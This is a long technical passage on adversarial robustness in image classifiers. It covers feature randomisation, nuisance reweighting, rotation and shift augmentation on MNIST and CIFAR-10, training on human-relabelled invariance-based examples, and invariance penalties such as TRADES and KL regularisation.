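The same randomisation removes the non-robust features as well as the overly robust one, without any adversary. Ordinary training on the randomised data gains nothing from the weak features, so its best classifier is sign(x₁), which withstands every perturbation below 0.5.

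Randomising helps much more on unsanitised data. At k = 100, the weak features vary almost ten times as much as they did in the dataset, and their noise overwhelms the other two terms of F. The classifier that was 99.4% accurate on the sanitised data would then agree with the oracle on only about 64% of inputs. The oracle is sign(x₁), so the classifier learned from randomised data always agrees with it. This comparison is biased in favour of randomising, because the model's oracle depends only on x₁, the feature that randomising leaves alone.

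### Is the right perturbation bound enough?

On the sanitised data, adversarial training with any bound between 0.01 and 0.5 also leads to sign(x₁), so a developer who knew this range would not need to randomise anything. But real images have no single right bound, and even in the artificial task, a bound in that range protects the classifier only while x₁ is the best clue.

If x₁ is misleading 10% of the time and everything else stays the same, sign(x₁) is 90% accurate and sign(x₂) is 95.5% accurate. For every bound from 0.01 to just under 1, the most robust classifier on the sanitised data is sign(x₂), so adversarial training selects the uninformative feature even at a bound that leaves every true label unchanged. It switches to x₂ as soon as x₁ is wrong more often than x₂, which at α = 0.1 means more than about 4.5% of the time.

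Randomising still works in this case, but it reduces accuracy more. The best classifier on the sanitised data would be about 97.5% accurate, and the one that uses only x₁ would be 90% accurate, a loss of 7.5 percentage points. The loss can never exceed δ, because x₁ alone gets 1 − δ of the labels right. The loss is small in the main example because the noise there is small. A developer would lose much more accuracy on the usual test set with a dataset where the features that matter are hard to read.

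### How thorough the redrawing has to be

Redrawing x₂ for only some of the training examples leaves it correlated with the label. If x₂ is redrawn for half of them, it still matches the label 73% of the time, and if it is redrawn for nine in ten, it matches 54.5% of the time. This hardly matters for an ordinary classifier, since x₁ is a much better predictor. But when adversarial training uses a bound above 0.5, x₁ is no longer usable and the remaining correlation is the only way to beat chance, so the best robust classifier will use it however weak it is.

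In a related experiment, *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) added an artificial clue to some CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, at a position that correlated with the class, and then used augmentation to shift the clue around. For some pairs of starting positions, the shifted clues in the two classes still occupied separate areas, so position still revealed the class, and the augmentation made the clue harder to learn without eliminating it. Shifting the whole picture by random cropping sometimes gave higher test accuracy than shifting the clue alone, because cropping also moved the useful features and made rarer views of the animals more common.

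A single redraw can also fail by chance. In a sample of 10,000 examples, a feature unrelated to the label will typically have a correlation with it of about 0.01, positive or negative. That is about as strong as the real correlation of each weak feature in the sanitised data. A network that saw one fixed redraw many times could combine these chance correlations and become fragile again. Tsipras and colleagues similarly note that, in their own model, brittle features can arise from noise when the training set is finite. Redrawing the values every time an example comes up in training avoids this problem.

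Reweighting is an alternative that leaves the inputs alone. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the word nuisance for a variable whose relationship with the label can change from one setting to another, such as the background in pictures of cows and penguins. Their "nuisance-randomized distribution" is the one in which nuisance and label are independent, so that either animal is equally likely to stand on grass or on snow. To imitate it, they multiply the weight of each training example by

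$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid \text{nuisance})},$$

the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label among examples with the same nuisance value. Applied to x₂ in the sanitised data, this gives examples in which x₂ matches the label a weight of 0.52, and the rare mismatches a weight of 11. The classifier then sees x₂ match the label half of the time.

Reweighting works only if such mismatches exist. If every cow in the dataset stood on grass, no weights could produce a cow on snow. If a small dataset had only a few mismatches, they would be weighted so heavily that their accidental peculiarities would matter a great deal. Augmentation can create the missing combinations. Puli and colleagues' other method can too, by training a generative model to produce new images for any chosen pair of label and nuisance.

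### Somebody has to know the features

In the artificial task, the features are numbered and we know that only the first one counts. Photographs don't come with such a list, and we can't derive one from the dataset. Puli and colleagues explain that a single distribution has one fixed relationship between inputs and labels, so we can't tell from it which parts of that relationship might change.

The need for outside knowledge remains in recent work. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, in the models it analyses, entirely to non-robust features. It then asks how to find useful but non-robust features, and how to replace them with robust ones without losing accuracy. Randomising answers neither question, because it removes features that someone has already identified,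 and it preserves accuracy in Tramèr and colleagues' model because the classifier can still use x₁.

Comparing several sources of data can help identify which features to ignore. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, assume that the training images come from several known domains, such as different hospitals. For each of ten augmentations, including changes of brightness and hue, rotations and flips, they train a classifier to predict which domain an augmented image came from. They keep the augmentation that makes this prediction hardest, because it should destroy the features that the domain causes. They report that this method consistently did better than the alternatives on three benchmarks.

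However, the selection depends only on how well a classifier can predict the domain, which is correlated with the label in the cases that matter. An augmentation that removed the evidence for the label could therefore also score well. Ilse and colleagues say that the list itself relies on prior knowledge, and that they know of no method that can learn such symmetries purely from observational data.

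It may also be easier to specify the features that matter than to list all those that don't. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) make copies of the training data and corrupt the features known to have a stable relationship with the label, such as the shape of a cow's head. Whatever still predicts the label in these copies is probably a nuisance, and they use it to train models that don't rely on its correlation with the label. They test the method on tasks that include telling waterbirds from landbirds and detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Nobody has to list every nuisance, but a person still has to know which features to corrupt.

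### Features that cannot move alone

We can redraw x₂ without touching x₁ because they are separate numbers. The bright-pixel count, however, depends on the same pixels that form the digit. Thickening the strokes raises the count, but if they get too thick, the loops of an 8 close up and people can no longer read it. The range of counts that leaves the digit readable may be too narrow to completely break the count's correlation with the label.

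Ilse and colleagues turn this requirement into a formula. Suppose an image is the result x = f(h_d, h_y) of some process f, where h_d stands for the features that should not matter and h_y for those that reflect the label. An augmentation is adequate if

$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big)=f\big(\text{do}(h_d),h_y\big),$$

where do(h_d) means going back before the picture existed and setting h_d to a random value. In other words, altering the finished image has to give the same result as changing the scene and taking a new photograph. Changing the colours at random might meet this condition for a landscape behind a camel, at least approximately. Real augmentations may miss some of the irrelevant features or alter relevant ones, and Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no way to check.

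Even a perfect redraw may not be enough if a feature mixes the nuisance with the label. One such feature is how strongly an animal stands out from its background, which depends on both. Puli and colleagues (2021) show the difficulty with a task in which the aim is to predict a number y in the presence of a nuisance n. The classifier's place is taken by a predictor that sees only two noisy measurements:

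$$u=y-n+\text{noise},\qquad v=y+n+\text{noise}.$$

In each setting n equals a·y plus noise, and a differs between settings. If we redraw n independently of y in training data with a = 1, the best prediction of y under the example's variances is about 0.30u + 0.38v. This equals 0.68y + 0.09n plus noise, so it still depends on n. Because u is noisier than v, the best prediction puts more weight on v and leaves some of n uncancelled. This does little harm while n is unrelated to y. In a setting with a = −10, however, the average squared error would be about 1.6, whereas always predicting the average of y would give an error of 1.

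In the sum u + v, n cancels out, leaving 2y plus noise. Puli and colleagues therefore add a second condition to the randomising, allowing only summaries of the input given which the nuisance provides no further information about the label. They prove that predicting from such a summary is never worse than ignoring the input, however the nuisance relates to the label. Redrawing is sufficient in Tramèr and colleagues' task, because no feature there combines x₁ with the others.

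### When the feature does matter

The oracle in the artificial task is sign(x₁) by definition, so x₂ is known to be uninformative. With real data, a developer can easily misjudge which features are uninformative. Random changes of hue are harmless for recognising handwritten digits, but they would remove most of the difference between a lemon and a lime. A classifier trained with them would be invariant to a change that alters the true label, which is the same failure that randomising was supposed to prevent.

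Ilse and colleagues argue that an augmentation that damages some relevant features can still improve a classifier, provided it weakens the misleading correlation more than it weakens the real evidence. This argument is reasonable when the aim is higher average accuracy in new settings. It is less reassuring against an attacker, who can search for inputs on which the classifier has learned to ignore something relevant.

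## What happened when this was tried on handwritten digits?

A 4 is still a 4 when it is tilted slightly or shifted a few pixels. MNIST contains little such variation, so training on it does little to teach a classifier to ignore tilt or position. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on rotated and shifted digits with added pixel perturbations, to test whether this would stop the networks from becoming robust in the wrong way.

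### Rotate, shift, then attack

The range of rotations and shifts comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues' *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, about 10% of the width of an MNIST image. A 30-degree rotation is far short of the 180 degrees that would turn a 6 into a 9.

For every training image, Tramèr and colleagues drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift. They ran 40 steps of the pixel attack on each of the ten transformed images and trained on the one where the network did worst. This took 400 attack steps per image, compared with the seven that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. At bounds of 0.25 and above, training also needed a warm start, which means beginning from an easier setting.

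The test was more exhaustive. Engstrom and colleagues' grid combines five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations, which makes 775 versions of each digit. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 attack steps on every version, or 77,500 steps per digit. An attacker can usually find a pixel perturbation that fools the classifier by repeatedly moving in the direction that raises the loss, but Engstrom and colleagues found this unreliable for rotations and shifts, because the loss has many small peaks where the search gets stuck. Trying every point on a grid works much better, and it is feasible because there are only three numbers to choose.

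The training differs slightly from the remedy in the artificial task, which redraws the irrelevant features at random. Here the network trains on the hardest of ten draws, and the hardest tilt for a 1 may not be the hardest for a 7, so a weak link between tilt and label could survive. But every class still appears at a far wider variety of angles and positions than in the original dataset.

### Why lower robust accuracy was the aim

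With the augmentation, the networks could no longer reach high robust accuracy at large bounds. Tramèr and colleagues were hoping for this result, although it would normally count as a failure.

At a bound of 0.4, a perturbation can turn one digit into another, but robust accuracy still counts the original label as correct. A network can therefore score well only by using clues that remain after such a change. If the augmentation makes those clues unreliable, robust accuracy has to fall, as it did at large bounds in the artificial task.

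Robust accuracy could also have fallen for less interesting reasons. The test is harder because the attacker now chooses among 775 versions of the digit as well as among pixel perturbations, and a network might fail it simply because it classifies tilted digits poorly. The need for a warm start suggests that training was difficult at large bounds, so some of the drop may be due to training that did not reach a good solution.

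Blurring may also contribute to the drop. Five equally spaced shifts between −3 and 3 pixels include shifts of 1.5 pixels, and Engstrom and colleagues' code blends neighbouring pixels when a shift isn't a whole number of pixels. A pixel at a sharp edge between black and white then becomes medium grey, and even a tiny perturbation can push it to either side of the halfway point. Much of the robustness on MNIST comes from rounding pixels to black or white, which blurred edges make less dependable. If Tramèr and colleagues' version blends pixels in the same way, part of the drop would come from blurring rather than from tilt or position as clues to the class.

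### The augmented networks agreed with people more often

The second half of the experiment avoids most of these problems because it tests the networks on a fixed set of images, the invariance-based examples that people had relabelled. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with the human labels more often than networks trained without them. This matches the prediction from the artificial task, and a harder attack at test time can't explain it.

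However, augmentation undid only part of the damage from adversarial training, and the networks trained at large bounds still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because there were so few images. If people relabelled 37 of the 100 automated examples at a bound of 0.4, as the earlier results suggest, each of those images accounts for 2.7 percentage points of the agreement rate.

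The success was only partial, most obviously because tilt and position are just two of a digit's irrelevant features. Pen thickness, slant, size, and the way a writer closes a loop or crosses a 7 also vary without changing the digit. The bright-pixel count is a clear example of a feature the augmentation leaves usable. Rotating an 8 by 20 degrees or moving it by three pixels hardly changes the count, so it predicts the class about as well after the augmentation as before.

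Such leftover clues do the most harm at large bounds, where adversarially trained classifiers fall back on them. The same happens in the artificial task when the redrawing is incomplete. An augmentation that also varied thickness, slant and contrast should do better, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Training on digits that changed class

One can also show the network which changes it must not ignore. For text, researchers do this by having people edit a passage until its label changes. For digits, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues trained networks directly on invariance-based examples in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*.

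Their small network had the same architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used on MNIST. For the perturbation-based part of the training, they generated 1,000 perturbed digits in every iteration, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, and kept the original labels. For the invariance-based part, they used Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm to make a fixed set of 500 altered digits. Ten people labelled these, and each image received the label most of them chose. A separate set of 500 kept the labels the algorithm assigned.

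The next table shows the share of correct answers on three tests: the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test digits, 100 digits with adversarial perturbations, and 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. For the hand-altered digits, the correct answer is the one people gave.

| Training | Unmodified digits | Perturbation-based examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
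| Perturbation-based only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then invariance-based with algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Perturbation-based, then invariance-based with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then invariance-based with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Perturbation-based, then invariance-based with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds simultaneously, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

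The first two rows reproduce the sensitivity-invariance trade-off with a newly trained network. Adversarial training raised the score on perturbed digits from 0% to 88.9% but lowered the score on handmade ones from 80.0% to 57.9%.

The 57.9% may be worse than it looks. If the handmade digits are the two sets of 50 from the original study, people gave new labels to 13 of the 50 made at a bound of 0.3 and 44 of the 50 made at 0.4. A network that always gave the original label could then match people's labels on up to 43 of the 100 images.

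### Wrong labels and forgotten lessons

After training with the algorithm's labels, the standard network classified only 7.9% of unmodified digits correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing, and the adversarially trained network lost most of its resistance to perturbations.

Many of these labels must have been wrong. Rauter and colleagues describe the algorithm's label as that of the "starting input", which could mean either the digit before the alteration or the digit the alteration was meant to produce. In the first case, every successful alteration has an outdated label, and training on it teaches the network to ignore exactly the changes it should detect. In the second case, every failed alteration is mislabelled. For example, a network trained on an unconvincing alteration of a 3, labelled "8", learns to classify 3s as 8s. There would be many such failures, since many of the algorithm's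 alterations in the original study did not convince people.

Such a complete collapse is surprising from wrong labels on only 500 images, so something in the retraining procedure may have made it worse. But the labels clearly mattered, because the same procedure with human labels left the standard network at 95.0% accuracy on unmodified digits.

Consecutive training still did not work with human labels. The network that had first learned to resist perturbations improved from 57.9% to 67.0% on the handmade digits, but its score on perturbed digits fell from 88.9% to 52.1%, fluctuating strongly along the way. A likely reason is that the second stage contains no perturbed digits, so the loss does not reward the network for keeping the resistance it learned in the first stage, and each update can erode it.

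In simultaneous training, every iteration used newly perturbed digits together with the 500 human-labelled ones, so the loss always included both. The resulting network scored 79.0% on perturbed digits and 71.0% on handmade ones. Compared with perturbation-based training alone, this was 9.9 percentage points lower on perturbed digits and 13.1 points higher on handmade ones.

The standard network, which had never been trained on invariance-based examples, scored 80.0%, and no form of training on such examples beat that. When that network was retrained on human-labelled examples alone, its score fell slightly, to 77.9%. So the altered digits seem to have limited the harm done by adversarial training without making the network better at noticing real changes than ordinary training does. That is perhaps as much as one could expect from only 500 examples, repeated in every iteration.

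### Which network is best depends on the attacks

Rauter and colleagues compare the networks by imagining that a share ψ of all attacks is invariance-based and the rest perturbation-based. The combined score is then

$$\psi\cdot(\text{invariance-based score})+(1-\psi)\cdot(\text{perturbation-based score}).$$

Simultaneous training does better than perturbation-based training when its gain on one kind of attack outweighs its loss on the other. If 1 − ψ is the share of attacks that are perturbation-based, this happens when 13.1ψ > 9.9(1 − ψ), or ψ > 0.43. Standard training becomes best when 9ψ > 79(1 − ψ), or ψ > 0.898. Simultaneous training is therefore best when perturbation-based attacks make up roughly 10% to 57% of the mix.

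The advantage of simultaneous training varies a lot within that range. With equal numbers of both attacks, it scores 75.0% and perturbation-based training scores 73.4%, a difference of only 1.6 percentage points. The advantage is largest, at about 8.5 points, when a fifth of the attacks are perturbation-based.

A fixed mix is a slightly odd assumption for a security problem, because an attacker who can tell which kind works better would use that kind every time. The relevant figure is then each network's lower score. Simultaneous training is clearly best by this measure, at 71.0%, compared with 57.9% for perturbation-based training and 0% for standard training. An attacker who could choose separately for each image might do better still, but we can't calculate how much better from the published averages.

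All these comparisons use tests with 100 images. A score of 71% therefore has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range from 62% to 80%. If we treat the tests as independent, the standard error is 6.7 points for the gain of 13.1 points and 5.1 points for the loss of 9.9 points. Both differences fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The networks were all tested on the same handmade digits, so the comparison on them may be more precise than this calculation suggests, but checking that would require the results for individual images.

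The crossover points are therefore uncertain. If the simultaneously trained network had got five fewer handmade digits right, it would be the best choice only when perturbation-based attacks made up 15% to 45% of the mix. The paper also doesn't explain how it arrived at figures like 57.9%. One pass over 100 images can produce only whole percentages, so such a figure must have come from some other calculation, perhaps an average over repeated tests.

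Simultaneous training was also unstable. After 923 iterations, the network scored 87% on perturbed digits and 76% on handmade ones, much better than at the end of training. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping early, at such a point. This may well help, but the 87% and 76% are probably too optimistic, because choosing the point with the best test scores favors scores that are high partly by chance. A fair test would use one set of images to choose when to stop and another to measure the scores.

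### From digits to photographs

No one appears to have published a replication of either digit experiment or repeated either one directly on photographs. Rauter and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and larger networks. Repeating the experiments is hard partly because both need images whose labels people have checked by hand.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to extending this work. It mainly uses CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16/255, twice the usual one. At this size, some perturbed photographs look unchanged, while others start to resemble another class. In one example, a frog looks partly like a deer, but adversarial training still teaches the classifier to answer "frog".

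They first trained several existing methods at the larger bound. With PGD training, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, while robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 15.8% to 26.7%. With TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, clean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.3%, and robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 19.3% to 10.1% despite training against larger perturbations.

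Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the contradictory labels. Tramèr and colleagues hoped to see a network fail on MNIST for a similar reason, because a large bound required predictions that conflicted with the true labels. As on MNIST, training difficulties could also be part of the cause. Addepalli and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss stopped improving very early at large bounds and raising the bound gradually made training more stable.

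Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training starts with standard adversarial training and gradually raises the bound on perturbation size. Once the bound passes 12/255, the method alternates between two kinds of perturbed image. One kind should keep its true label. The attack creates these images by raising the loss as usual, but with a penalty for changing how the picture looks, as measured by a second neural network. Their training target is the classifier's output f(x) on the clean photograph.

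The other kind may have changed its label. Here the method finds a perturbation δ′ at a bound of 16/255 or more and uses the target

$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha) f(x+\delta'),$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The target for the deer-like frog might then be mostly "frog" with some "deer". This does for photographs roughly what human labels did for Rauter and colleagues' digits, except that the network's own output takes the place of the people. The justification is that large perturbations computed from a robust network tend to look, to people, like the class the network now predicts.

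Using the network in place of people saves a great deal of labelling, but it is circular. If the network's output stays the same after a change that people would notice, the training target repeats the mistake. The method can therefore only reinforce sensitivities that the network already has.

Addepalli and colleagues report better results than existing methods at both 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The tests at 16/255 measure resistance to perturbations that are meant to leave the true label unchanged. Addepalli and colleagues say an ideal defence would also give the new label when people would, but they don't test this because human labels are hard to obtain. Their results therefore can't show whether the network would call the frog a deer once people did.

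## Is it better to vary a feature at random, vary it adversarially, or build the invariance in?

In the digit experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained on the hardest of ten random versions of each image, a compromise between varying a feature at random and varying it adversarially. A developer can also penalise the network whenever its output differs between two versions of an image, choose a network whose structure accounts for rotation, or turn every image to a standard orientation before classifying it.

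Small rotations and shifts are convenient for comparing these methods because a tester can try nearly every combination. Most of the results below use the same grid as the digit experiment, which comes from Engstrom and colleagues. It contains 775 versions of each image, with rotations of up to 30 degrees. An image's transformation set is all the versions of it that keep its label. Grid accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly in all 775 versions.

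### What random copies teach

Random augmentation draws a new rotation and shift each time an image comes up in training. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, worked out what this does to a kernel classifier, which computes a fixed list of features φ(x) and combines them with learned weights w into a score. Let t be a random copy of x, and let ψ(x) be the average of φ(t) over all copies. If the copies' features stay close to this average, a Taylor expansion of the loss ℓ gives

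$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(w\cdot\phi(t);y)\big]\approx \ell(w\cdot\psi(x);y)+\tfrac12\,\ell''(w\cdot\psi(x))\,\text{Var}_t\big[w\cdot\phi(t)\big].$$

The first-order term of the expansion is zero because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. This leaves the ordinary loss on the averaged features, plus a penalty on how much the score varies between copies. The curvature of the loss, ℓ″, sets the weight of the penalty.

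On MNIST, Dao and colleagues found that the averaging term and the variance penalty together match the true objective better than the averaging term alone. They also tried a small neural network, where the theory holds only roughly because the network learns its own features. Training it on the averaging term alone gave nearly the same result as training without augmentation, so the variance penalty probably accounts for most of augmentation's effect in neural networks.

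This explains a weakness of random augmentation. Variance is an average, so rare failures hardly affect it. Suppose the correct score is 1, the loss is the squared error, and a network outputs 1 for 774 versions of an image and −1 for the remaining one. The average loss is 4/775, or about 0.005, but the worst loss is 4. Random augmentation does little to correct that one failure, even though an attacker needs only one version that fails.

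Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracy on unmodified images, on one random version of each image, and on the worst version in the grid:

| Dataset | Training | Unmodified | Random version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Random copies | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Hardest of ten copies | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
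| CIFAR-10 | Random copies | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest of ten copies | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random copies | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Hardest of ten copies | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

"Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness" concludes that random augmentation offers relatively little robustness, but its results differ by dataset. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised grid accuracy (accuracy on the worst rotation and translation in a grid) by only 1.5 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by ten. It raised grid accuracy by 70 points on MNIST and 56 on CIFAR-10. Even so, the CIFAR-10 network got 91% of random versions right and only 59% of worst versions, a gap to be expected when training controls the average error rather than the worst case.

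### Searching for the hardest copy

Adversarial training needs a way to find the hardest version of an image, and the gradient search used for pixel noise is unreliable for rotations and shifts. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.7% of images correctly after 200 gradient steps. Picking the worst of ten random versions of each image reduced accuracy to 20.1%, and searching the full grid reduced it to 2.8%. The gradient attack alone would have made the network look fairly robust.

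The full grid is too slow for training, so Engstrom and colleagues train on the hardest of ten random versions of each image, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training. As the table shows, this worst-of-10 method beat training on random copies on all three datasets. On ImageNet, it did so without the loss of clean accuracy.

They also tried a vote at test time, in which the network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the image it receives and the most common answer is used. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on a slightly larger range (40 degrees and 4 pixels), the vote raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 81.5% after worst-of-10 training and from 61.7% to 76.5% after training on random copies. So random copies with a vote did better than worst-of-10 without one. The vote moves some of the computation from training to use, since every prediction needs several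 passes through the network. It also requires a network that already handles random versions well. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4% and still left grid accuracy below 8%.

A grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Adding a shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling, with five values each, would turn 775 versions into almost 97,000. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) suggests an evolution strategy instead. For each training image, the algorithm stores the hardest transformation found so far, tries a random one nearby, and keeps the new one if it is harder. It searches more widely after a success and more narrowly after a failure. When the image comes up again, the search continues from where it stopped.

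### Penalising disagreement

Adversarial training compares the network's output on the hardest copy with the label. One can also compare it with the output on the original image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tested several penalties of this kind. Let f(x) be the network's list of class scores, p(x) the class probabilities computed from them, and G(x) the transformation set of x. The squared-distance penalty is

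$$R_{\ell_2}(f,x)=\max_{x'\in G(x)}\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2,$$

and the KL penalty is

$$R_{\text{KL}}(f,x)=\max_{x'\in G(x)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the penalty, where the developer chooses the weight λ. A third variant, adversarial logit pairing, uses the squared distance but picks the copy with the highest loss, not the one whose output differs most from the original's.

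The best-known method of this type is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed for pixel noise. They divide a classifier's robust error into two parts: the images it gets wrong without any perturbation, and the images it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each part:

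$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The weight β corresponds to λ above (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). L is the cross-entropy. If the clean prediction p(x) serves as the target in the second term, that term equals

$$-\sum_c p_c(x)\log p_c(x')=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+H(p(x)),$$

where H is the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is. The entropy doesn't depend on x′, so the cross-entropy and the KL divergence select the same hardest perturbation. If we drop the entropy from the training loss, TRADES is ordinary training plus a KL penalty, with a region of pixel perturbations in place of the transformation set. The KL penalty of Yang and colleagues has the two predictions in the opposite order, which Zhang and colleagues also allow.

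The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. For a small CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation bound of about 8/255, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with β = 6 had a robust accuracy of 56.6% and a clean accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The penalty doesn't use labels, so it can be applied to unlabelled images.

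How well a penalty on disagreement works depends on which changes it covers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the accuracy-robustness trade-off with points on a line, where the true label switches every ε. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on unmodified points but has a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time by both measures. As β grows, TRADES approaches this constant classifier. But every point in the example is within ε of a point with the other label, so the bound includes changes that should alter the classifier's answer. With small rotations, a developer can avoid this problem by choosing a range in which the label stays the same.

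### The theorem behind the penalty

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, requiring invariance doesn't exclude any of the most robust classifiers. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one transformation set, and call a classifier invariant if its prediction is the same throughout each set. Its robust loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in G(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Theorem 1 shows that if the available functions include all the invariant ones, every minimiser of the robust loss is invariant. It also shows that if a zero penalty guarantees invariance, as it does for the squared-distance and KL penalties, then minimising the ordinary loss subject to a zero penalty also minimises the robust loss.

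For the first part, suppose a classifier makes several different predictions within one transformation set. An attacker can reach all of them from any image in the set and will choose the one with the highest loss. Replacing them all with the single prediction that has the lowest average loss over the set removes that choice and lowers the robust loss. The second part follows because an invariant classifier has the same loss on every version of an image, so its robust loss and ordinary loss are equal.

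The penalty therefore pushes the network towards a property that the best solution has anyway. Adversarial training has the same ideal solution, but in practice it has to approach it with an imperfect search and a limited number of images. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a penalty of exactly zero, so it cannot tell us which method gets closer with a real network. (A second theorem gives conditions under which the most robust classifier also has the lowest ordinary loss.)

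The requirement that each image belong to only one set rules out regions of pixel noise, because they overlap. A long enough chain of small perturbations leads from any image to any other, so a classifier that was constant on each region would give every image the same output. Rotations of up to 30 degrees around each image overlap in the same way. Yang and colleagues avoid this by limiting each set to versions that occur in the data, such as photographs of a scene taken at angles between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right. Because a given photograph's angle is unknown, the search has to cover 30 degrees in both directions. This includes some versions outside the set, so training minimises an upper bound on the robust loss.

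### Penalties against random and hardest copies

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used a 32-layer network for all methods except those in the last four rows of the table, and averaged most results over five training runs. The columns give clean accuracy and grid accuracy.

| Method | SVHN clean | SVHN grid | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid |
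|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random copies | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Squared-distance penalty on random copies | 96.3% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 71.6% |
| KL penalty on random copies | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst-of-10, squared-distance penalty | 96.5% | 92.6% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Worst-of-10, KL penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
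| Worst-of-10, logit pairing | 96.3% | 92.0% | 90.1% | 75.9% |
| Gradient search, KL penalty | 96.1% | 92.4% | 90.0% | 78.9% |
| Equivariant network (G-ResNet) | 96.1% | 25.1% | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| G-ResNet, random copies | 95.1% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Equivariant transformer, random copies | 95.6% | 84.2% | – | – |
| Spatial transformer, random copies | 95.6% | 79.3% | – | – |

Adding the KL penalty to worst-of-10 training reduced the grid error from 28.8% to 22.5% on CIFAR-10 (a relative reduction of 22%) and from about 9.7% to 7.3% on SVHN (24%). The penalty required little extra computation.

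The result for random copies with a KL penalty is perhaps the more useful one. This method needs only one copy of each image per step instead of ten, yet on both datasets it did slightly better than worst-of-10 without a penalty, though not as well as worst-of-10 with one. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to random copies raised grid accuracy by 15 points, while switching to the hardest of ten copies without a penalty raised it by 13.

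Dao and colleagues' analysis suggests why the KL penalty helps so much. Random augmentation already implicitly penalises variation between copies, but the curvature of the loss fixes the weight of that penalty. For small changes in the scores, the KL divergence has almost the same form as this implicit penalty, so adding it with a large λ mostly increases the implicit penalty's weight.

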